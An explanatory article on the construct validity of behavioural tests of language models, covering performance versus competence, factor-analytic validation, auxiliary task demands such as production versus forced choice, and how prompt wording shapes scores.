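# Behavioural tests of language models: validity, and adapting prompts to abilities the models lack

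## What a behavioural test measures and what makes it valid

A behavioural test assesses a language model by its answers to chosen questions, without looking inside the model. Researchers have given language models logic puzzles, grammar judgements, moral dilemmas and false-belief tests, which are short stories psychologists use to check whether a child understands that another person can be mistaken. Most of these tests are now benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. People usually want to use the score to learn whether the model has a broader ability, such as reasoning, doing mathematics or keeping track of what others believe. The ability a tester wants to measure is the target ability, which psychologists call the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about that ability.

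Psychologists have worked on this problem with human subjects since at least the 1950s. It is harder with language models, because testers cannot safely assume, as they can with people, that the subject can count to ten, remembers how the question began or knows that this is a test.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

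P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Everything a model writes comes from this loop. The prompt is the text a person types to start the loop.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so a tester can either grade what the model writes or compare the probabilities of continuations she has chosen. For example, she can check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", without asking the model a question about grammar.

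The probabilities come from training. Developers run a network with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) over an enormous quantity of text and nudge the parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual explanation for why this should produce anything worth testing for reasoning: people wrote the text while arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a network that predicts the text better also models the products of those activities better.

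A network that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text in a likely way, which may not be an answer. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may produce four more quiz questions, because many web pages contain quizzes. Its failure to answer a bare question is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the fact. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on requests paired with good responses, and usually on ratings of its own outputs. It mostly answers the questions it is given.

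Prompts come in a few standard forms. A zero-shot prompt contains the question, sometimes with instructions, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question to show the model what sort of answer is expected. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can help because each becomes part of the text the network processes next. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) compares a direct answer to mental arithmetic and a chain of thought to working with pen and paper. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to make better use of such steps. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters. Because the same network can fail with one prompt and pass with another, a test score always measures a model's performance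 with a particular prompt.

### Performance and competence

Whether a wrong answer is misleading depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a system adds correctly whenever it gets a sum like "347 + 589". A tester then gives it a word problem: Anna has 347 stamps, which is 589 fewer than Ben has; how many has Ben? The system subtracts because of the word "fewer" and answers 242 instead of 936. This answer is misleading if the test is meant to measure addition, since the system can add, but it counts as a real failure if the test is meant to measure solving word problems, which includes understanding the sentence. A score can also overstate ability, as when a student gets full marks by copying every answer from her neighbour.

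Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recounts his reason. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and they lose track of sentences that pack several clauses inside one another. They know the past tense of "swim" and how clauses nest, but their attention or working memory (the capacity to hold things in mind while using them) falls short. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

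Chomsky's version is about what a system knows, and that word may sound too human for a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf avoid it. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard "under fair testing conditions". An earlier version of the same article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), had "ideal conditions" instead. The newer wording excludes conditions so favourable that the system succeeds by luck, for example because the right answers happen to be very common tokens. Conditions are fair when nothing else obstructs the mechanisms behind the ability. This definition is better, but it depends heavily on what counts as "fair", so two researchers can agree about every answer a model has given and still disagree about its competence because one thinks the test was unfair.

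So a tester can make two kinds of error. She can credit an ability that is absent, as a teacher does with the student who copied, or deny one that is present, as happens to the system that adds and to the well-prepared student who panics in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study language models guard against only the first. They say researchers readily infer from a bad score that an ability is missing but refuse to infer from a good score that it is present. They suspect anthropocentric bias, which is judging a system by human standards without a reason for applying them. Kearns describes the opposite habit, in which AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities. Neither work counts how often these habits occur. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the people who announce a model's scores are often not the people who dispute them.

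The standard used to score a test can also be wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) drew 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of common sense, moral judgement, humour and reasoning about other minds, and put them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a task that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants gave one remark in that set, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, but the answer key labels it unsupportive, so a model that answered like most people would be marked wrong. Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the questions are matters of judgement, so the 69.7% figure shouldn't apply to a mathematics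 test.

Human averages also measure performance rather than competence. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how people do on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples. It cautions that its averages reflect what paid online workers typically do at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers, or tighter time limits, might have changed them. Whether any human can solve a puzzle at all is a question about competence, and the answer should stay valid for longer.

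### Firestone's species-fair comparisons

Firestone wrote about the strange mistakes of image classifiers. A network that recognises oranges well may call one a power drill after a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. Firestone argued that many researchers had been too quick to conclude from such errors that machine vision works nothing like ours, and that psychologists who compare infants or animals with adults know not to infer a difference in mind so readily from a difference in behaviour.

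Babies drop their toys as though gravity were news to them. But babies also have poor control of their hands, and when experimenters instead show them objects that either rest on a surface or float in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim picked up some signs and short phrases and never acquired the syntax. In the infants' case a change of test revealed knowledge. In Nim's case a change of test made the apparent lack more credible. (Psychologists call a change of this sort, which removes an obstacle and leaves the target ability alone, an accommodation.)

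A comparison that makes such allowances is what Firestone calls "species-fair", and he found three ways in which vision researchers had already managed it.

One approach is to give the machine human limits. Elsayed and colleagues looked for image alterations that would fool a classifier even when the image first passed through a model of the human retina. The alterations that still made the network classify a cat as a dog had visibly doglike features, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

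Another way is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "nothing in particular". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, participants tended to pick the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

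Alternatively, the tester can fit the task to each subject. Ullman and colleagues found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a photograph drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size, while networks' accuracy declines gradually. But they had selected the patches through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches through experiments on a network instead, the network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

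One difference between people and networks remained after all of this. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to decide whether two shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial, and every network stayed at or near chance. Sharper eyesight can't explain the human advantage, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concluded that the difference was deep, at least for networks of that design.

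The evidence in these cases varies in strength. Agreeing with a machine more often than chance is far from seeing as it does, and Firestone expects that a model of the retina won't explain every case. The evidence also all concerns pictures rather than text, so his argument applies to language models by analogy, which is how Millière and Rathkopf use it. His principles also don't specify how many adjustments a tester must try before concluding that the ability is absent.

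### Three accounts of validity

Fairness concerns the conditions of a test, but a prior question is what makes the test measure the target ability. Psychologists have given three influential answers, which Freiesleben (2026) sets out for machine learning readers in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A false-belief test illustrates how the answers differ.

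Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological (law-related) account in 1955. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable things. A false-belief test is then valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. For example, they should correlate with scores on other tests of understanding minds, but only weakly, if at all, with scores in geography.

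Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane shifted the question of validity to how people interpret and use a score. On their inferential account, an interpretation is valid if the evidence justifies that conclusion for that use. A school that wants to choose a tutoring program by its false-belief score would have to defend every step from the score to the decision, including the consequences for pupils.

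Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity (2004) is the simplest to state and the most demanding. A test of an ability is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. For the false-belief test, models must have some ability to track beliefs, and those with more of it must score higher because of it.

Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models should adopt the nomological account. His reasoning comes to this:

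1. Researchers credit models with reasoning, theory of mind or even morality on the strength of benchmark scores, and the public understands those words as it would if they described a person.
2. Researchers who make such claims owe an account of what the words mean and how a score bears on them.
3. The causal account requires the ability to exist inside the model as a cause of its answers, and for complex abilities nobody has shown that it does.
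4. The inferential account carries no such requirement, but it offers a researcher little help in working out what "reasoning" is.
5. The nomological account supplies a meaning through relations to other abilities and leaves open whether any single thing inside the model corresponds to the word.
6. So the nomological account suits current research best.

Defenders of the causal account will dispute the third premise, and interpretability research could give them evidence. Interpretability researchers look inside networks for the components that produce particular behaviour. If they found one for reasoning, the ability would exist in the sense Borsboom requires. Freiesleben replies that the mechanisms found so far are mostly narrow, such as those for the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. This reply depends on the current evidence, so later findings could undermine it.

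Defenders of Borsboom's view have a stronger reply. They can accept the third premise and conclude instead that if no such ability exists in the model, no test measures it, and researchers should stop saying otherwise. Freiesleben calls this too restrictive because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. That may well be true, but a word can be useful for description even if no test validly measures what it names, so someone who holds Borsboom's view can accept Freiesleben's point and still deny that the tests are valid.

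The inferential camp can answer the fourth premise by saying that Freiesleben misdescribes the disagreement. Kane himself held that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually require a nomological network. Freiesleben rightly cites this as a concession, but it also means that a follower of Kane can adopt the whole network and still ask whether a given use of the score is justified, as some recent proposals for validating benchmarks do. Freiesleben comes close to agreeing, since he accepts that the inferential tradition will have something to add once there are better theories of the abilities and attention turns to law and ethics. His remaining claim is that working out what the word for an ability means should come first.

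The fifth premise faces an old objection from Borsboom, that hardly any term in psychology has a network rich enough to define it. Freiesleben has a good answer. Psychologists have thin networks partly because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, but researchers can give a language model as many tests as they like.

### The two classic threats

Building a network before writing any tests protects against construct underrepresentation, the first of two familiar threats, in which a test covers too little of the ability. A test of "reasoning" that uses only number sequences (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, what next?) leaves out deduction and planning, so a model could score perfectly while being very bad at both. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities with three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow tasks such as continuing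 a sequence, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning, and the top layer is a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence. A researcher who follows him writes a benchmark for each narrow task and combines the results into a weighted score for the broad ability.

She then compares that score with scores for other abilities, to guard against the opposite threat, that the test also measures something else. Psychologists call this construct-irrelevant variance, and Freiesleben calls it construct overrepresentation. For example, the stamp problem, used as a test of addition, also measures reading. The extra factor can lower a score, in which case it is called an auxiliary demand. It can also raise a score, as in data contamination, when a model saw the test questions during training and reproduces the answers from memory. In convergent analysis, she checks whether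 reasoning scores correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory. In discriminant analysis, she checks whether they are independent of scores for things the theory treats as separate from reasoning, such as emotional intelligence.

These checks can miss a weakness that all the models share, which is an important limitation when testing language models. The checks rely on correlations, which reflect only what varies from one model to the next. If a reasoning test unintentionally requires counting, and every model in the sample is equally bad at counting, then every score drops by about the same amount and the correlations look normal. Only a different version of the test would reveal the problem.

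When the scores conflict with the theory, the researcher can't tell from the conflict alone which one to give up. Freiesleben mentions studies in which models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a surprising combination under the theory of human cognition. The reasoning test may be poor, or reasoning in a language model may not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmark first, since benchmark design is immature.

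### Putting numbers on validity

Kearns tried to run such checks on a large scale. He used BIG-Bench Hard results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which publicly tracked open models until it closed in March 2025. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of tasks on which no language model beat the average human rater when the tasks were selected. His data cover 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, including spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. All the questions are multiple choice, and the software counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

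The standard tool for this in psychology is the latent factor model:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists a subject's scores on the tests, *f* lists its unobserved abilities, the table *L* gives the weight of each ability in each test, and *e* is error specific to each test, such as error caused by confusing phrasing. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have a large weight on it (convergent validity), and a test of something else should have a smaller weight on it (discriminant validity).

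Kearns thought this tool would mislead for language models, because they differ in a way people don't. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so a factor that looks like general intelligence might only be size. Computer scientists have a rival method, observational scaling laws, which does use size. But it extracts abilities by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation and leaves no room for error in individual tests. Kearns combined the two into what he calls the structured capabilities model:

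*B*′ = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

*n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly each ability rises with *n*, and *E* is again error. *B*′ contains the scores after a transformation that accounts for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as models grow.

Scores on the 19 subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. The ordinary factor model found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variation. The structured model split this factor into three sizeable ones (41%, 36% and 14%). Kearns interprets the first as simple enumeration and parsing, the second as reasoning steps together with an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, as tracking changing states. He concludes that the general factor was a proxy for model size.

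His own figures make that conclusion doubtful. He also fitted a version that used the transformed scores but left size out, and it split into nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have produced them. The version with size did better on fit statistics that penalise complexity, but the version without it did better on the usual measures of absolute fit.

The test of prediction is weaker still. Kearns withheld each subtask in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the missing one. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone, and it beat the scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks. He reports that its advantage over the scaling laws is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of that advantage comes from a single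 subtask, on temporal sequences. The thesis shows that size alone predicts poorly and that validity can be tested numerically, but it doesn't establish that these three factors are abilities. Kearns acknowledges that his model supports no causal claims, and that the factors are harder to interpret because he let the data determine them instead of testing a theory of abilities stated in advance.

Kearns and Freiesleben disagree about where a network for language models should come from. Freiesleben would start with the human theory and revise it, partly so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect. Kearns thinks that adopting that theory unchanged gives a distorted picture of the models. One failed attempt supports him: Ilić and Gignac (2024) sorted leaderboard tasks into Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities and could not get an acceptable fit for 591 models. This is limited evidence against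 Freiesleben's starting point, because they had to assign existing benchmarks to abilities by reading their descriptions, and the benchmarks weren't designed to measure those abilities. In a fairer trial, researchers would follow Freiesleben's order of work and write new tests for each narrow task in the theory before looking at the correlations.

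## Auxiliary demands: what a test requires besides the ability it targets

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that isn't part of the target ability and can lower the score. If the problem about Anna's stamps is meant to test addition, reading is an auxiliary demand. Developmental psychologists have long argued about such demands, because a child who fails a test may have misunderstood the question or forgotten part of it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to language models and measured how much the demands lowered the models' scores.

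Auxiliary demands are separate from the difficulty of what is being tested. "4817 × 936" is harder than "4 × 9", but both test only multiplication, so a model that gets only the easy one right has shown a limit in its multiplication. If a tester turns "4 × 9" into a story about four farmers with nine hens each, the multiplication is as easy as before, but the model also has to find it in the story. A tester can remove that demand and keep the test hard by dropping the story and using long numbers. Hu and Frank point out that a story can raise the score if its content is familiar. In that case the story isn't a demand, even though it is still unrelated to multiplication.

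### Conditions and kinds

Millière and Rathkopf give two conditions for an auxiliary demand. The requirement has to lower performance, and it has to be conceptually independent of the target ability, so that a system could have the ability and still not meet the requirement. Their example is about grammar. A tester can ask a model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Following the rules of grammar and answering questions about grammar are different skills, so the question adds an auxiliary demand if models do worse with it. (Researchers dispute which method is the fairer one, but the example shows what the conditions mean.)

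A requirement can lower performance for some subjects and not others. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that having to count letters in a puzzle may hinder language models without hindering people. Whether a requirement is independent of the target ability depends on how the tester defines that ability, as with the stamps.

Millière and Rathkopf call a cause outside the ability that lowers the score an auxiliary factor. A task demand like the grammar question is one kind, and a limit on computation during the test is another. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can run its internal processing for a variable number of rounds before it produces a word. In one test item, someone put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With the same question and the same model parameters, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and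 the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

Mechanisms inside a network can also interfere with each other. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The network memorised the sums in its training data and also formed a general method that works for new sums. The memorised answers interfered with the general method, which kept scores on new sums low until further training removed them. A tester who saw only those low scores might have concluded that the network had no general method. Rewording the question can help when the problem is a task demand, but here the tester would have had to look inside the network.

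### The demand gap

Hu and Frank expected the same demand to cost less capable models more, as it costs younger children more. To check this they needed a measure of the cost. The demand gap is the difference in score between a version of a test with few auxiliary demands and a version with many. For tests with right and wrong answers, they computed it as a difference of log odds, where *p* is the share of correct answers:

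gap = ln[*p*(few) / (1 − *p*(few))] − ln[*p*(many) / (1 − *p*(many))]

Suppose a small model scores 80% on the version with few demands and 50% on the version with many. Its gap in log-odds is ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. A larger model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75.

Log odds account for a percentage point being harder to gain near the top of the scale. An improvement from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while an improvement from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. But the choice of scale can change which of two gaps is larger. The gap between 99% and 97% is 1.12 in log odds, and the gap between 60% and 50% is 0.41, although it is five times as large in percentage points. Anyone who reports that a gap shrinks with model size should therefore say which scale they used.

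### What Hu and Frank found

Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They made two comparisons between versions of a test, each in two domains.

A tester can have the model write its own answer (production) or check which answer on a fixed list the model assigns the highest probability (forced choice). Hu and Frank expected forced choice to demand less, because a model can rank the right answer above the listed wrong ones and still write something else. They tested this on analogies, where the model had to continue rows of digits that follow a hidden rule, and on "reflective reasoning" problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50.

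The other contrast is between asking a model about language and measuring its probabilities. In the word prediction test, each passage ends in a word that a reader can guess only from the whole passage. Hu and Frank measured the probability of that word directly after the passage, and again after a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. In the grammar test, they compared the probabilities of two sentences, and separately asked the model which one was more grammatical, presenting each pair in both orders.

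In all four domains, the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The table gives the test for an interaction between size and method, which would mean that the advantage of the low-demand version depends on model size. The *p*-value is the probability of an interaction at least this large if there were none.

| Domain | Many demands | Few demands | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | write the digits | rank listed answers | *z* = 2.631, *p* = 0.009 |
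| Reflective reasoning | write the answer | compare the correct answer with the tempting one | not significant |
| Word prediction | ask for the next word | measure the word's probability | *t* = 7.654, *p* = 0.005 |
| Grammar | ask which sentence is better | compare sentence probabilities | *z* = 1.995, *p* = 0.0461 |

The null result for reflective reasoning arose because larger models gave the tempting answer much more probability than the correct one, and so were not better at these problems. Small models gave the correct answer ($1.50) slightly more probability than the tempting one ($3), but they gave other, atypical answers more probability than either. That slight difference is poor evidence of reflection, so the version of the test with fewer demands may have credited small models with an ability they lacked.

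The Pythia models didn't fit the pattern either. Their gap stayed about the same at every size in both reasoning tests. In the grammar test, the gaps for both Pythia and OLMo stayed about the same, and both families scored near the 50% expected from guessing when Hu and Frank asked them the question. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia differs because it had less training data, about 207 billion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for most of the other families. They also suggest that the gap might start to shrink at larger sizes, but this is untested.

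Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank took ten snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in training and tested each on analogies and word prediction. The ability appeared earlier on the low-demand versions. The probability of the right word rose quickly and levelled off when measured directly, but rose more slowly when measured after the question. The interaction between method and training time was significant for analogies (*z* = 2.639, *p* = 0.008) and for word prediction (*t* = 24.41, *p* < 0.0001).

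The word prediction result is the most convincing of the four. Guessing complicates the comparison of production with forced choice, because a model that lacks the ability will pick the right one of two options half the time but will almost never write the right answer by luck. The formula doesn't correct for this, so such a model would show a large gap despite having no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids the problem because both versions have two options, but its *p*-value of 0.0461 is above 0.0125, the threshold after the usual correction for testing four domains. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each question about language.

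### Larger and newer models

These models were small even by the standards of 2024, and none had instruction tuning. Later tests on larger models suggest that the gap can reverse. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on about a thousand sentence pairs. Below 70 billion parameters, comparing probabilities gave more correct answers than asking the model, but from 70 billion upwards it gave fewer. The interaction between model size and method was significant (*p* < 0.0001).

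Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, made the same comparison in 101 languages and reported the gaps in plain accuracy. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap for Gemma 3 base models fell from 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 7 at 27 billion. For the largest instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model, the gap averaged −6 points across all the languages.

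The accuracy figures suggest that the gap turned negative because both scores fell after instruction tuning, and the probability score, from the supposedly easier version of the test, fell further. The base version of the same Gemma 4 model scored 85.6% when measured by probabilities and 84.4% when asked. After instruction tuning, it scored 76.1% and 82.3%. A demand gap can therefore shrink without any improvement in the model, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a newer model has overcome the demand.

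For production and forced choice, the newest evidence comes from medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers six pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same provider. Accuracy dropped by 31.3 points when the researchers removed the answer choices. The larger models led the smaller ones by 10.1 points with the choices and by 13.4 without them, and the lead grew in all six pairs. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern, but the same uncertainty about guessing applies. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), researchers made models less capable by pruning them (removing some of their parameters). This harmed the models' written answers more than their multiple-choice answers in every setting tested. The researchers declined to state a general law about size, because one small model did not fit it.

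### Which version has fewer demands?

Hu and Frank admit that their concept of auxiliary demands is informal. In practice they used two rules of thumb, both of which have exceptions: a test has low demands if it resembles what the network did in training, as measuring probabilities does, or if it restricts the possible answers, as forced choice does.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found an auxiliary demand in tests that compare probabilities. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models on emphasis. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is a strange one. Small models did better when he compared probabilities. The larger Gemma 4 models did much better when he showed them both sentences and asked which was better. The largest scored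 95.3%, the highest in the experiment.

Pasternak's explanation is that language models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted. Both replies are therefore improbable regardless of where the emphasis belongs, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. This rarity matters less when the sentences are already in the prompt. If he was right, stranger marks of emphasis should lower accuracy more for the probability method than for asking, so he replaced the capitals with random strings of symbols such as "$:#". Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally further for probabilities, and the number of cases in which asking was significantly better rose from five to twelve. This is good evidence that measuring probabilities has a demand of its own, at least for text a model would seldom write.

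Forced choice can also be harder for a model than writing an answer. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a document 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

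Hu and Frank reply that West and colleagues made the choices hard on purpose. That answers the 19% figure, which reflects the same kind of difficulty as the long multiplication. It doesn't fully answer the result on ten datasets, because West and colleagues wrote deliberately hard options for only two of the 13. But the ten-dataset result is less of a threat than it seems, because it compares models with people, and a model can choose worse than people do and still choose better than it writes.

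The format of a multiple-choice question can also add a demand. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, distinguishes two ways to score these questions. The tester can label the options with letters and see which letter the model predicts, or put each answer after the question in turn and compare the answers' probabilities. The first method requires the model to match answers to letters, which small base models often can't do. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later series of OLMo models, describes small base models as requiring the version without letters. Hu and Frank used that version, so their results don't extend to the lettered questions in most benchmarks.

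The two versions of a test may even measure different abilities. Song and colleagues found that most of their models did well both when asked about grammar and when scored by probabilities, yet the two methods often disagreed about particular sentences. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both methods measured the same ability and asking a question only added a demand, they should agree more closely in models that can cope with the question. If the abilities do differ, the demand gap is partly a difference between them, and calling one version purer assumes that it measures the right ability.

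### Can any failure be excused?

A critic can also object that the concept of auxiliary demands makes it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability. Whenever a model fails a test, a defender can attribute the failure to something else the test required.

A tester can check a claim that an auxiliary demand caused a failure. If the claim is right, removing the demand should raise the score. The pattern of errors can also help. In the *n*-back test of working memory, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that weak models, even with detailed instructions and demonstrations, made errors that fit a different *n*, so they seemed to be doing the wrong task. Intermediate models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and drift into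 another as their errors accumulated. The strongest models scored about 85% to 90% with *n* between 8 and 10.

So low scores on this test don't simply measure how much a model can hold in memory, though they also don't show that the weak models have good memories. It is doubtful that the drift has an auxiliary cause, since retaining an instruction is arguably part of working memory.

None of Firestone, Hu and Frank, or Millière and Rathkopf says how many proposed demands a tester has to rule out. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model, which would settle some cases. When that isn't possible, it seems reasonable to ask the defender to name the demand before the next experiment, as Pasternak did, and to count the result against the defender if removing the demand makes no difference.

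### Analogies in Amharic

Sometimes a demand is so heavy that the test reveals almost nothing about the target ability. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) presents a method for building tests of analogy from a language's own proverbs, and applies it to Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Each question gives a short modern story and four proverbs. In one Japanese item, a teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out, and the right proverb advises tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Of the three wrong proverbs, one shares the right proverb's theme, one resembles the right proverb but has a different theme, and one is unrelated.

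They gave these tests to 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, without worked examples. Gemma 3 27B scored 83.0% on a similar test in English, 86.0% in Japanese, 70.1% in Arabic and 41.3% in Amharic, where guessing would give 25%. That was the highest Amharic score, and most of the other models scored close to chance.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom attribute the models' poor results in Amharic to weak command of the language rather than weak reasoning, and the errors are their best evidence. A model that understands the question but reasons imperfectly should choose the related proverbs more often than the unrelated one. This happened in Arabic, where the resembling proverb accounted for 34.4% of the errors and the unrelated one for 26.9%. In Amharic the errors divided almost evenly, with 32.9% for the resembling proverb, 34.7% for the one on the same theme and 32.4% for the unrelated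 one. Even large models strongly favoured certain answer positions in Amharic, and they did little better than small ones.

Flaws in the test itself may partly explain the results. A language model wrote the stories, and the models that checked them flagged 35.3% of the Amharic items, partly because the checkers sometimes failed to give a valid rating. Excluding the flagged items changed the accuracy of the top five models by at most 1.3 points, which is reassuring, but models with poor Amharic are poor judges of which items to flag. A native speaker read 100 of the stories and found them all coherent.

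Reading may not be the whole problem. A model might follow the story but not know what the proverbs mean, since a proverb's wording often reveals little of its meaning, and its errors could then look just as random. Asking a few plain questions about what happens in each story would help separate these explanations.

Whether the language is an auxiliary demand depends on the target. Haj Ahmed and Grissom want to measure what they call cultural reasoning, which they define as bound to a language and its culture. Knowing Amharic is part of that ability, so 41.3% is a low score for it. If the target is analogy in general, the language is an auxiliary demand, and the score is no evidence that the models can't reason by analogy. Translating the questions into English would remove the demand, but Haj Ahmed and Grissom argue that a proverb's cultural meaning doesn't generally survive translation.

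Comparing two versions of the test in Amharic might not reveal the demand either. In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, Chen and Jumelet found that the gap between the two methods was only about 4 points for both the smallest and the largest instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, because the models did badly with both methods. A small demand gap can mean that a test makes few extra demands, or that the model lacks something both versions require.

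## How evaluators write and score a prompt for a model

Auxiliary demands often come from choices that look minor, such as how to phrase the question, whether to show an example first and what to count as an answer. People adapt to most of these choices because they have taken tests before and can guess what the tester wants. A model has only its training and the prompt to go on. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) gives 14 pieces of advice for running cognitive tests on models, and later studies have tested some of it.

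A grammar test from 2023 is a useful example because critics have since redone much of it. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight grammatical phenomena. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical. They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatical. The models answered correctly 57.2% of the time, while always answering yes would have scored 50%. They judged the sentence grammatical in 74.7% of their answers (60.0% for davinci2, 89.1% for davinci3 and 75% for ChatGPT). None of the three beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, where 80 native speakers did far better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models had not learned the rules of grammar as people do.

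### Instructions

Each model's prompt was the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" followed by the sentence. The human participants saw the same question, but they also knew that they had signed up for an experiment, that they would see 110 sentences, and that they should press C for correct and N for incorrect.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object that the question also tests understanding of the term "grammatically correct". Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this kind of complaint, arguing that a model unable to do the task would have shown a warning, as ChatGPT may when asked to upload a video of itself, and that no warnings appeared. This is weak evidence, because a model can do the wrong task without any warning, as weak models seem to have done in the *n*-back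 test. Dentella and colleagues also argued that critics could excuse any failure by calling the test unsuitable for models. This second argument doesn't apply to Hu and colleagues, who identified a specific demand and ran the test without it.

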